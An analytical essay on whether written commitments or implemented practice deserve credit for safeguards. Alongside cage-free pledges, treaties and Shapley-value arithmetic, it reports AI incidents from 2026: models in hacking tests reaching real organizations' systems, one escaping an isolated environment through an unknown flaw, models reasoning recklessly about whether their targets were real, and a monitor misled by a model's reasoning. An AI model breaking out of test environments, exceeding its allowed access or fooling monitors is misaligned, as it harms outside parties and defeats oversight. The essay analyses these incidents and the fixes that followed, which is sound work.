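### Why stop at practice?

The hardest question for this view is why a practice that protects nobody should earn credit when a text is denied credit for that same reason. Means–ends decoupling, in which an organization follows its policies without achieving their purpose, produces such practices. Research on an aid organization in Sri Lanka describes how it came to follow a prescribed accounting ritual while falling short of its mission. Someone who looked only at practice would see that the gap between policy and practice had closed, record an improvement and credit whoever brought it about,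 even though the organization was falling short for the people it existed to help.

Anthropic's hacking tests raised the same problem in 2026. Before releasing a model, the company gives it "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. To measure the model's full ability, the company runs it without the filters that block hacking in released versions. This makes isolation from the internet an important safeguard, since it confines the model to fictional targets.

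According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts said the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the connection. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found that models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The two it had reached by the end of the month had not noticed the access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

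In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. It also wants a monitor that can end a run as soon as the model goes beyond the exercise.

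Those who favor crediting practice could credit Anthropic for running the tests but not for isolating the machines, which it did not do. But they would have had to check whether the machines could reach the internet to know this, and that check is already a test of whether the safeguard works. Until July, an observer inside the company who only watched staff set up the environments, write the instructions and complete the runs would probably have listed isolation among its practices.

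In OpenAI's incident that month, models escaped from a test environment that really was isolated and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explained that OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw, whereas Anthropic's had no barrier to break. Someone who credits practice rather than effect would give OpenAI credit for isolation and Anthropic none, although both companies' models reached real systems. That result is defensible, but it needs an argument, and defenders of practice have offered several.

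### What an actor controls

One argument for crediting practice is that it is the last step a company controls. OpenAI could seal its test environment but could not guarantee that no unknown flaw existed. A company can train its staff and maintain its equipment and still fail because of something it could not foresee. It seems strange for credit to depend on events the company could not influence.

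This excuses only the failures that a company could not have discovered. Anthropic could have tested the connection before the runs began, and it listed such validation among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Defenders of practice should therefore count testing as part of the practice, because a company that installs a safeguard and never tests it has done less than one that does both, even if neither has an accident.

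The argument that actors deserve credit for the last step they control also supports crediting legal texts, which is more than its defenders want. Adopting a law is often the last step a legislature controls, since others have to carry it out, so legislators would deserve credit for passing it. Knowing what each actor controls helps to decide what to expect from them, but it doesn't show that engineers matter more than legislators.

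### What anyone can measure

A more practical argument is that outsiders can sometimes find out whether a test took place but can rarely measure how much harm it prevented. Measurement is hardest for the rare disasters that many AI safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a safeguard halves the annual chance of a disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 90% without the safeguard and 95% with it, so a decade without one would provide almost no evidence about whether the safeguard worked.

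Even when harm occurs, its causes can be hard to establish. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September, it had re-run parts of the records with altered evidence, examined the models' internal activity, and concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, even though it had the complete transcripts and access to the models. Few people who judge a safeguard from outside will have either.

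This argument uses practice as a stand-in for effect because effect is hard to observe, so when someone can measure effect, the measurement should take precedence. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably, but a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. These results are a good reason to credit the two kinds of monitor differently, which a list of the company's practices would not do.

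Bromley and Powell's warning about inspections applies here too. If funders counted the tests a developer ran, they could expect more tests but not necessarily better ones.

### Whether luck should count

The remaining argument is that crediting safeguards for their effects makes credit depend on luck. Anthropic reviewed its internal tests and found that models had exploited various faults in the tests' isolation, but none of these had led to a breach of outside systems. Anyone judging by results would rate these tests as better isolated than Irregular's, though the difference may be partly due to chance.

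In one of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after realizing that its target was real. In July, Anthropic cited this as one of its reasons for "cautious optimism". When the company later restarted the model from various points in the record, the model usually kept attacking. Anthropic concluded that the original decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome". Someone who had credited the model's training for its restraint would have relied on a single run.

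The objection about luck is stronger against praise than against credit. If a badly designed test happens to reveal a dangerous flaw, the people who ran it still helped prevent the harm. Luck matters more when someone uses past credit to decide what to fund or copy, because a practice that succeeded by chance may well fail next time.

Defenders can avoid the problem by crediting a practice for how much it reduced the risk, whatever happened afterward. A strong barrier would then earn credit even if a model eventually got through it, and having no barrier would earn none even if no model ever tried to leave. But this concedes more than either of the other arguments, because it makes credit depend on the effect one could reasonably expect a practice to have. Running the safeguard is no longer enough, and someone has to have good evidence that it works.

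That version of the view gives a sensible answer in Anthropic's case. Anthropic and Irregular deserve credit for running the hacking tests, but not for isolation that the affected machines lacked. If those machines are now isolated, much of the credit belongs to the people who reviewed the transcripts and introduced the new checks. OpenAI deserves some too, because Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

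## The case for dividing credit between text and practice

Crediting both Anthropic's reviewers and OpenAI for better isolation means accepting that several parties can help produce one safeguard. People who hold a third view of credit apply this idea throughout, treating drafting a text, adopting it, putting it into practice and enforcing it as separate contributions, each credited for the difference it makes. A legislature and an engineering team can then both deserve credit for the same test, and the task is to estimate how much each deserves.

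### Stages of success

Researchers who study protest movements have long had to decide when one has succeeded. In 1975 the political scientist Paul Schumaker distinguished five levels of government response to protesters. Officials can agree to hear them (access), put their demand up for debate (agenda), pass a law (policy) and carry it out (output). At the fifth level (impact), the law relieves the grievance that started the protest.

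A campaign for testing AI models before release could get a law passed and still fail. It would fail at the output level if no developer ran the tests (policy–practice decoupling), or at the impact level if the tests missed the danger (means–ends decoupling).

Researchers have often studied only whether policy changed, partly because, as *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* points out, changes in government policy are relatively easy to study. Amenta and colleagues (2010) urged scholars to study what movements do after setting the agenda. Andrews and Edwards (2011), in a review of American advocacy organizations, list winning a favorable policy and shaping how officials carry it out as different forms of influence. An organization that is good at one can be poor at the other.

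Mississippi in the 1960s shows why the distinction between text and practice matters. President Johnson's War on Poverty rested on the same national laws everywhere, but local people had to set up the programs, often against resistance. In *Social Movements and Policy Implementation* (2001), Andrews compared poverty programs across Mississippi's counties from 1965 to 1971 and added case studies of individual places. He attributed the civil rights movement's influence on the programs to its local organizations, resources and leaders, which he called its "infrastructure".

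Banerjee, Young and Schwartz covered more of the South in a later study, *Social Movement Targeting and Policy Outcomes*. They examined where federal antipoverty money went between 1965 and 1968 and concluded that pressure from movements was pivotal in enforcing the policy. They also found that disrupting businesses that opposed reform was effective, although activists usually concentrate on the government. Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020) reported that spending was almost 50% higher in counties where the movement was active.

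The national laws were the same in every county, so they cannot explain why some counties got more money. Local organizers have a strong claim to credit for the extra money, although movements may also have grown in places that would have attracted more funding anyway. Congress also deserves some credit, because without its laws the organizers would have had no federal program to influence. Activism did not always help implementation, however. School desegregation in Mississippi favored local white elites and excluded activists, and communities with sustained activism had much less desegregation in the 1970s.

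### The difference a text makes

The basic calculation compares two chances:

*credit to the text = chance of the practice with the text − chance of the practice without it*

If a developer has a 70% chance of testing its next model with a law in place and a 50% chance without it, the law contributes 20 percentage points. The same subtraction gives the contribution of a drafter, an engineer or a regulator. Someone who drafts a bill that a colleague would have drafted equally well makes little difference, even if the bill was necessary.

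"Without it" refers to the same developer in the same circumstances, but without the law. Confusing this with a different developer that the law doesn't cover can easily lead to the wrong answer.

Suppose ten companies sign a pledge to let outsiders test their models. Five already allowed such testing and would have continued without the pledge, two start because of it, and three do nothing.

| Signatories | Testing with the pledge | Testing without it | Difference |
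|---|---|---|---|
| Five that already tested | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Two that start because of it | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Three that do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The pledge produced two safeguards, though counting texts would give ten and counting practice would give seven. Checking whether signatories keep their word excludes the three that do nothing but still counts the five that would have acted without the pledge.

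Those five are an example of the *selection effect*. Companies that already follow a practice are more likely to sign a pledge to follow it, so signatories differ from other companies before they sign. Suppose that ten more companies refused to sign, and that one of them allowed outside tests both before and after the pledge. The testing rate rose from 50% to 70% among signatories and stayed at 10% among the others. Of the current gap of 60 percentage points, selection accounts for the 40 that existed before anyone signed, and the pledge accounts for the other 20. The same problem affects any comparison of AI companies that signed a pledge with those that did not.

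Comparing each group with its own past gives the right answer here, since the number of signatories that test rose from five to seven and the number among the others did not change. The comparison would fail if the two new testers had signed because they were about to start testing. The pledge would then deserve no credit, but the before-and-after figures would be the same.

The subtraction can also increase a text's credit. If one of the five companies kept its tests only because it had signed, and would otherwise have dropped them to save money, the pledge deserves credit for that company too. The result can be negative, as it may have been for the unused incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac studied.

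### When text and enforcement need each other

Subtraction becomes harder when two contributions depend on each other. In a second invented example, a law without enforcement changes what two companies do, while inspectors without a law change nothing because they have no rule to apply. The two together change what six companies do.

Without the law, none of the six companies would have changed, so the formula gives the law a credit of 6. Without the inspectors, four of the six would not have changed, so it gives the inspectors 4. The credit adds up to 10, although only six companies changed, because the formula counts the four companies that needed both the law and the inspectors twice.

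The *Shapley value*, a method from cooperative game theory, avoids this double counting. Each contributor's credit is the amount it adds when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. With two contributors, there are two orders.

| Order of arrival | Added by the text | Added by enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Text, then enforcement | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Enforcement, then text | 6 − 0 = 6 | 0 |
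| Average | (2 + 6) ÷ 2 = 4 | (4 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2 |

Of the six companies that changed, two would have changed because of the text alone, so the text gets full credit for them. The other four needed both the text and enforcement, so credit for those is split equally. This gives the text a total of 4 and enforcement 2.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommended the method to people who compare charities. He listed the properties that distinguish it: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, the order of events makes no difference, and a contributor who never changes anything gets nothing. His vaccination example has the same structure as the law and its inspectors. A government vaccinates 30% of a state's 10 million people, and a charity's reminders then raise the figure to 35%. Reminders would achieve nothing without clinics, so the charity gets credit for half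 of the extra 500,000 vaccinations, and the government gets credit for the other half and the first 3 million.

The Shapley value also handles the opposite case, in which either contributor alone would have been enough. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so the world would still have had it if one of them had never worked on it. Simple subtraction therefore gives both men zero credit, while the Shapley value gives each half. The same could apply to a state law and a company's own policy if each would have kept a test running without the other.

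### A field that discounts its pledges

Animal advocates have had to make estimates like these for real pledges. Since 2005, campaigners have pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Donors want to know how much the resulting pledges achieve, and an estimate that counted every hen covered by a pledge would overstate the campaigns' effect.

In *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* (Rethink Priorities, 2019), Saulius Šimčikas estimated what the pledges that campaigns had won from companies by the end of 2018 would achieve. Those companies used an estimated 210–270 million hens a year in the United States and 100–300 million elsewhere. He subtracted 79–180 million hens that would have been cage-free without the campaigns, partly because several American states had banned the sale of eggs from caged hens.

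Part of this subtraction corrects for selection. German retailers made four of the six largest global pledges, which covered about 40 million of the 67 million hens in the global pledges he had data on. About half of their stores were in Germany, where more than 90% of hens were already cage-free, so the retailers could keep much of their promise without changing what they did.

Šimčikas next reduced the total to account for broken promises. He expected companies to follow through for 48–84% of the hens covered by cage-free pledges. For pledges about broilers, chickens raised for meat, his range was 1–94%, which is too wide to be informative. In the United States, he thought that 18–26% of eggs would have been cage-free without corporate campaigns and that follow-through would be 33–85%. At the midpoints of both ranges, 22 of every 100 hens covered by a pledge would have been cage-free anyway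 and 46 of the other 78 would benefit, so the pledges would deserve credit for fewer than half of the hens they covered.

He also asked how long the credit should last, since a law or a change in shoppers' tastes might eventually have had the same result, and settled on 4 to 36 years. The estimate left out the future cost of making companies comply, which could be large. Compassion in World Farming, one of the campaigning groups, attributes half the cost of a commitment to winning it and half to following up.

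Many of the pledges came due at the end of 2025. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a research review for advocates, reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled 64% of the cage-free pledges due by 2025, compared with 93% of those with a 2024 deadline. They had fulfilled only 6% of the broiler pledges due by 2025, and 76% of the companies that made those pledges had publicly reported no progress. A cage-free pledge requires one visible change, while the broiler pledge has five requirements, including slower-growing breeds that cost more to raise.

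The 64% falls within the range that Šimčikas predicted, but it doesn't confirm his forecast. He predicted a share of hens, while this figure counts companies, so a small hotel chain weighs as much as a national grocer. He also assumed that campaigners would spend little on compliance, and they have spent a good deal. According to Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren’t cage-free* (2026), supermarkets sell more than half of American eggs, and Kroger and Walmart are far behind their goals. About 48% of the country's egg supply is cage-free, whereas Šimčikas had calculated that 62–80% of American hens would need to be cage-free by 2026 for companies to keep every pledge.

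One grocer's record shows how a pledge and later pressure can work together. Ahold Delhaize, the owner of Food Lion and Stop & Shop, promised in 2016 that its own-brand eggs would be cage-free by 2022, according to Neerman (2026), in *Ahold Delhaize transitions to cage-free eggs in the US by 2032*. In 2019 it extended the promise to all its eggs, with a deadline of 2025. It later postponed that deadline to 2032 and missed the original date. Campaigners protested at its headquarters and bought Super Bowl advertisements, and in March 2026 the company agreed to set targets every two years and report its progress annually. If its eggs are cage-free in 2032, some of the credit will belong to the people who spent a year pressing the company, and some to the original pledge, because it gave them a broken promise to point to.

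These follow-through figures don't measure what the pledges changed, since a company that already sold only cage-free eggs when it signed also counts as having kept its promise. Mendez and Peacock (2023), in *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*, tried to estimate that change. They used data on pledges, laws and hen housing in 44 countries from 2006 to 2018 to see how housing within each country changed as pledges accumulated. In their preferred model, each additional pledge is associated with an increase of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living cage-free. By that estimate, the 16 pledges that Canadian food businesses made in 2017 would affect about 147,000 hens.

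Mendez and Peacock have moderate confidence in this result. In their simpler linear models, the effect was 0.014 points and not statistically significant. The estimates for laws varied even more: the estimated increase in the cage-free share from introducing a law was 0.04 points (not significant) in their main model and 5.2 points (significant) in the linear ones. They give statistical reasons for preferring the main model, but the two kinds of model would lead to very different divisions of credit between pledges and laws. They also left open whether laws and pledges strengthen or weaken each other, which one would need to know to calculate Shapley values.

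### What the arithmetic leaves open

Dividing credit requires a guess about what companies would have done without the text, and critics can object that nobody can observe this. But the rival views also depend on guesses. Someone who credits a pledge with all ten signatories assumes that none of them would have acted without it, and someone who credits it with only the seven that test assumes the same about those seven. Stating the guess at least allows others to dispute it.

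Records can also narrow the guess. If five signatories tested before the pledge and seven test after it, the pledge can have prompted at most two to start. It may also have kept some of the five testing, which internal budgets or the people who ran the tests could help establish. An estimate can still be useful when the remaining uncertainty is large, as with the range of 9 to 120 chicken-years per dollar. Šimčikas found that the campaigns affected more than one chicken-year per dollar even under very pessimistic assumptions, which may be all a donor needs to know.

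A harder problem is that the stages influence one another. In Tilcsik's study, for example, the budget formula brought in the specialists who later put it into practice. Cage-free laws and pledges also affect each other. Šimčikas cites the view that a 2008 ballot measure in California helped bring about McDonald's 2015 pledge, which preceded a series of others. Once companies had pledged, they had less reason to oppose new laws. For simplicity, he stopped counting a pledge's effect once a law took over, but he acknowledged that the pledge might have helped the law pass.

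Defenders can reply by dividing credit among decisions instead of stages. If a legislature creates a rule and funds its inspectors in the same vote, that vote gets all the credit for changing the six companies in the example. If an agency head later decides whether to send the inspectors out, that decision can be credited separately. This works when the decisions are few and known. When laws and pledges have influenced each other for fifteen years, it is more honest to estimate their combined effect without assigning shares.

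Weighting every order equally is also a choice. *Shapley values an introductory example* acknowledges that no way of assigning credit is mathematically correct. Since laws usually come before their enforcement, one could assign credit using only the order that occurred. The text would then get 2 and enforcement 4, reversing the result of the average. Sempere objects to this method because it rewards people for arriving late. In his example, two donors must each give $1,000 for a project to go ahead, and one waits for the other to pay so that she can claim the whole result. The objection is weaker for regulators, who can seldom choose to act before the law exists.

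The shares also depend on who counts as a separate contributor. Suppose enforcement requires both inspectors and a court, and neither is any use without the other. If they are counted separately, the text, the inspectors and the court share the credit for the four companies that needed enforcement. The text's credit falls from 4 to about 3.3, and enforcement's total rises from 2 to about 2.7, although what each contributed hasn't changed. In Sempere's vaccination example, splitting the government into ten necessary agencies reduces the charity's share from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000.

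Counting old habits as contributors causes similar trouble. Five companies in the first example tested before they signed. If the pledge alone would also have been enough to make them test, then the habit and the pledge are like Newton and Leibniz, and the Shapley value gives the pledge half the credit for each company, raising its total from 2 to 4.5. One can avoid this by treating whatever existed before the pledge as background, but then the order of events matters after all.

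Reporting credit as a range shows how much these choices matter. With one law and one body of inspectors, the text gets credit for two to six companies and enforcement for zero to four, depending on how one divides the four companies that needed both. A foundation deciding what to fund next doesn't need to settle that division. If the law already exists and nobody enforces it, funding inspectors would change four more companies, while funding a duplicate law would change none.

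## Whether voluntary pledges changed what AI companies do

Voluntary pledges have no inspectors, so a pledge changes what a company does only if the company chooses to keep it or outsiders press it to. When companies sign a pledge and then do most of what they promised, people who credit written commitments tend to assume that the pledge was the cause, while people who credit implemented practice suspect a selection effect, meaning that the companies that signed were already inclined to do those things. This is a question of fact, and the evidence on AI comes mainly from promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024.

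### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, report on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

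Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as the promises to advance privacy and protect children.

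The average score was about 53%.

| Signed | Companies | Highest score | Lowest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | OpenAI, 83% | Inflection, 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | 8 | IBM, 53% | Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI, 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | 1 | Apple, 13% | Apple, 13% | 13% |

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The published article gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, and only the first is possible. The 16 companies could each earn one point on each of three indicators, for a total of 48. Eleven companies earned none and no company earned all three, so the other five could have earned at most ten points, or 20.8%. The 17% figure corresponds to eight points. Most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish evidence, so some companies that scored zero may have security measures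 they did not disclose.

The highest average, 92.2%, was for labeling AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies did not develop audio or image models and received the points because they had nothing to label. This matters most for companies with low scores. Scale AI met 11 of the 30 indicators, and four of those were for labeling. Without these four indicators, its score would fall from 37% to 27% (7 of 26). Anthropic's would fall only from 80% to 77%. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was still 83.9%, higher than for any other commitment.

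Companies also earned points for things they had other reasons to do. All 16 had reported their models' capabilities, which, as Wang and colleagues note, the market clearly rewards. All 16 also got a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The government created that institute after 15 of the companies had signed, so the officials who set up the consortium arguably deserve some of the credit.

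A yes-or-no indicator also cannot show how well a company did something. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI reportedly squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. Yet OpenAI was one of only two companies in Wang and colleagues' study to earn the point for red-teaming across all the risks listed in the commitments.

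### Why the first signatories scored higher

The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed two months later scored 45%. The extra two months might explain a small part of this gap if signing changed companies, but both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. OpenAI, for example, had used outside red teamers since 2022.

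Inflection's score suggests that size and ambition predict the scores better than the date of signing. The other six early signatories averaged 74%, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. Inflection signed on the same day but was not a member, and it scored 37%, below the average of the companies that signed later. One company is weak evidence, however, and Inflection may have had few people left to keep its promises after most of its staff moved to Microsoft in March 2024.

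The study cannot show how much the pledge changed the companies' behavior, because Wang and colleagues had no baseline score from before the companies signed and did not score any company that never signed. They searched for evidence going back to the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for something it had done months before it signed.

A baseline could even reverse the apparent conclusion. Suppose the first group would already have scored 65% when it signed, and the second group 25%. The first would then have improved by 4 percentage points and the second by 20, so the group with the lower final score would have improved five times as much. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, partly to establish whether they did anything they would not have done anyway.

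### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. Four more companies had joined by the deadline.

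Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one by November of that year.

| Framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the company signed | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, OpenAI |
| Published after the company signed | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
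| Not published by November 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The four companies in the first row are a clear case of the selection effect. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) dates Anthropic's framework to September 2023, OpenAI's to December 2023, Google DeepMind's to the month of the Seoul summit, and Magic's to July 2024, before Magic joined the pledge. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that the drafters at Seoul took inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the influence ran partly from the companies to the pledge. METR, which grew out of ARC's testing work, had done much to popularize such frameworks.

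The pledge can therefore have prompted at most eight of the twelve frameworks. The timing suggests it prompted several. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 all published in the weeks before the Paris summit, and they probably wouldn't all have done so then without the pledge. Some of them might still have published a framework a year or two later, in which case the pledge deserves credit for the earlier date.

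A framework is itself a written commitment, so even if the Seoul pledge caused eight companies to write one, it might not have caused any new tests. The frameworks do describe tests, and some companies may have started running those tests because they had to describe them, but publication dates cannot establish this.

Publishing a framework did not always satisfy critics. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the pledge, reported a week after the deadline that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully met it. The group named Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, as well as Mistral, which had published nothing. xAI's framework was still a draft, and the company missed its own three-month target for finalizing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates the final version to 20 August.

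By 2026, the companies with the worst safety records included both signers and non-signers of the Seoul pledge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. xAI had signed and published a framework, Mistral had signed but not published one, and DeepSeek had never signed. The pledge's effect has also become harder to isolate because SB 53 now requires large developers to have a framework, so a company that keeps one today may be complying with California law rather than honoring its promise. Several of the companies with the most detailed frameworks have also weakened their promise to stop, which was the most demanding part of what they signed.

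### Two disputed promises

Counting kept promises requires agreement on what counts as keeping one. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024, both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team's share had never come close to 20%.

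The pledge's wording makes the breach hard to prove. OpenAI did not specify whether the team would get its share of compute evenly, at about 5% a year, or mostly toward the end. The amount was also based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it became a smaller part of the total as the company bought more chips. On the most generous reading, the team was only ten months into a four-year schedule when OpenAI chose to dissolve it. But OpenAI never published an account of what the team had received, so this reading depends on a plan that no one outside the company has seen.

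The promise had some substance. The team published research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for related work by outsiders. Estimating how much the 20% promise helped requires knowing what the team would have received without it. For example, if the team got 3% but would otherwise have got 1%, the promise helped even though OpenAI broke it.

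xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without the evaluation results that its draft framework had promised. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission. TechCrunch reported that Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. About six weeks after the release, xAI published a model card with the same date as its final framework.

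A researcher scoring xAI's disclosures would have recorded a broken promise in July but might have recorded a kept one in September. If Hendrycks was right, the tests had already taken place by July. The delay still matters because people were using Grok 4 for those six weeks while outsiders could not judge its risks. Public criticism, backed by the commitment in the draft framework, may have led xAI to publish the model card, or xAI may have been preparing it anyway. Drafts of the model card from before the release, if xAI kept them, would help settle which.

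### Treaties that screen and treaties that constrain

Political scientists have studied the same problem in governments for decades. Many countries have ratified human rights treaties that nobody enforces, and researchers have long records of both signatures and conduct. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) examined 166 countries over nearly 40 years in areas including torture, genocide and fair trials. Countries that had ratified treaties often had better records than those that had not. But once Hathaway controlled for other differences between countries, such as wealth and democracy, ratification was not reliably associated with better conduct, and in several cases was associated with worse.

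Hathaway suggested that ratifying a treaty can relieve pressure on a government. A country gets approval for expressing a commitment, and if monitoring is weak, it can enjoy that approval without changing its behavior. The companies Westphal and Zajac studied benefited in much the same way from incentive plans they never used.

*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) reached a similar result for 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. Ratifying a human rights treaty did not by itself improve a government's conduct and sometimes accompanied a decline. However, countries with more ties to international nongovernmental organizations treated their people better. The paper concludes that governments often ratify treaties for show, but that the treaties help make human rights a legitimate cause, which activists can then use against those governments. A model that estimates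 only the effect of a country's own signature would miss this benefit, because the cause becomes more legitimate everywhere.

Later work has weakened the claim that treaties do harm. Monitors have become better at finding abuses and stricter about what counts as abuse, so a country can get a worse rating without behaving any worse. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, adjusted for this changing standard and found that ratifying the UN Convention against Torture was associated with better conduct, the opposite of the earlier finding. AI companies could be misjudged in the same way. A developer that starts looking for incidents after signing a pledge will report more of them, and anyone counting reports would conclude that signing made it less safe.

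The most direct test of selection comes from Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade, and Simmons (2000) found that they usually kept this promise. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether signing made countries behave differently (constraining) or only identified those that would have complied anyway (screening).

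Von Stein modeled the decision to sign and later conduct together, in case something unrecorded, such as a government's commitment to open markets, affected both. If it did, countries that were more likely to sign than their recorded characteristics predicted would also be more likely to comply than predicted. She found strong evidence of this and little evidence that signing itself had an effect. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied by matching countries that signed with similar ones that did not, and still found that signing made a difference. Matching works only if researchers can observe the differences that matter, while von Stein's model depends on assumptions about the differences they cannot observe. The dispute shows how much the answer can depend on method, even with annual data on many countries. Studies of AI pledges cover only about 20 companies and have hardly any data from before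 those companies signed.

A pledge that doesn't change what companies do can still be useful if it reliably identifies careful developers. Customers could then choose a supplier by checking who had signed. But persuading a careless company to sign would not make it more careful.

### Chemical plants that pledged to pollute less

The closest parallel in business is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association adopted in 1989. A leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the industry feared new laws. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In its early years the program had no outside inspections and did not expel members that fell short.

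King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They could do this because American law required plants in both groups to report their toxic emissions, so the figures did not depend on what members chose to disclose. They found no evidence that joining had sped up improvement, and members had reduced their pollution more slowly than nonmembers.

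Selection into the program seems to have worked in the opposite direction from selection into the AI pledges. The companies that joined tended to pollute more for their line of business than those that stayed out, perhaps because they had more to gain from looking responsible. A researcher who compared the two groups only once, after the program began, would have found that members polluted more and might have blamed the program for a difference that already existed. Tracking each company over time avoided this mistake.

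Two later studies found mixed effects. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants. But in a companion study, the same researchers found that the program had greatly reduced accidents. One possible reason is that accidents are expensive for the company that has them, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If AI companies are similar, a pledge may do more for safeguards that protect the developer, such as preventing theft of model weights, than for those that mainly protect the public. The low scores on weight security in Wang and colleagues' study don't refute this, since companies have good reasons to keep such measures secret.

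None of this research shows that voluntary pledges never work. It suggests that they work best when somebody outside can use them.

### The White House accord of 2026

A new pledge offers a chance to collect better evidence. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), so he should share any credit the White House receives for the text.

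*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four commitments. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they hack into systems they were not meant to reach. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that the controls work. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and in September it had no dates.

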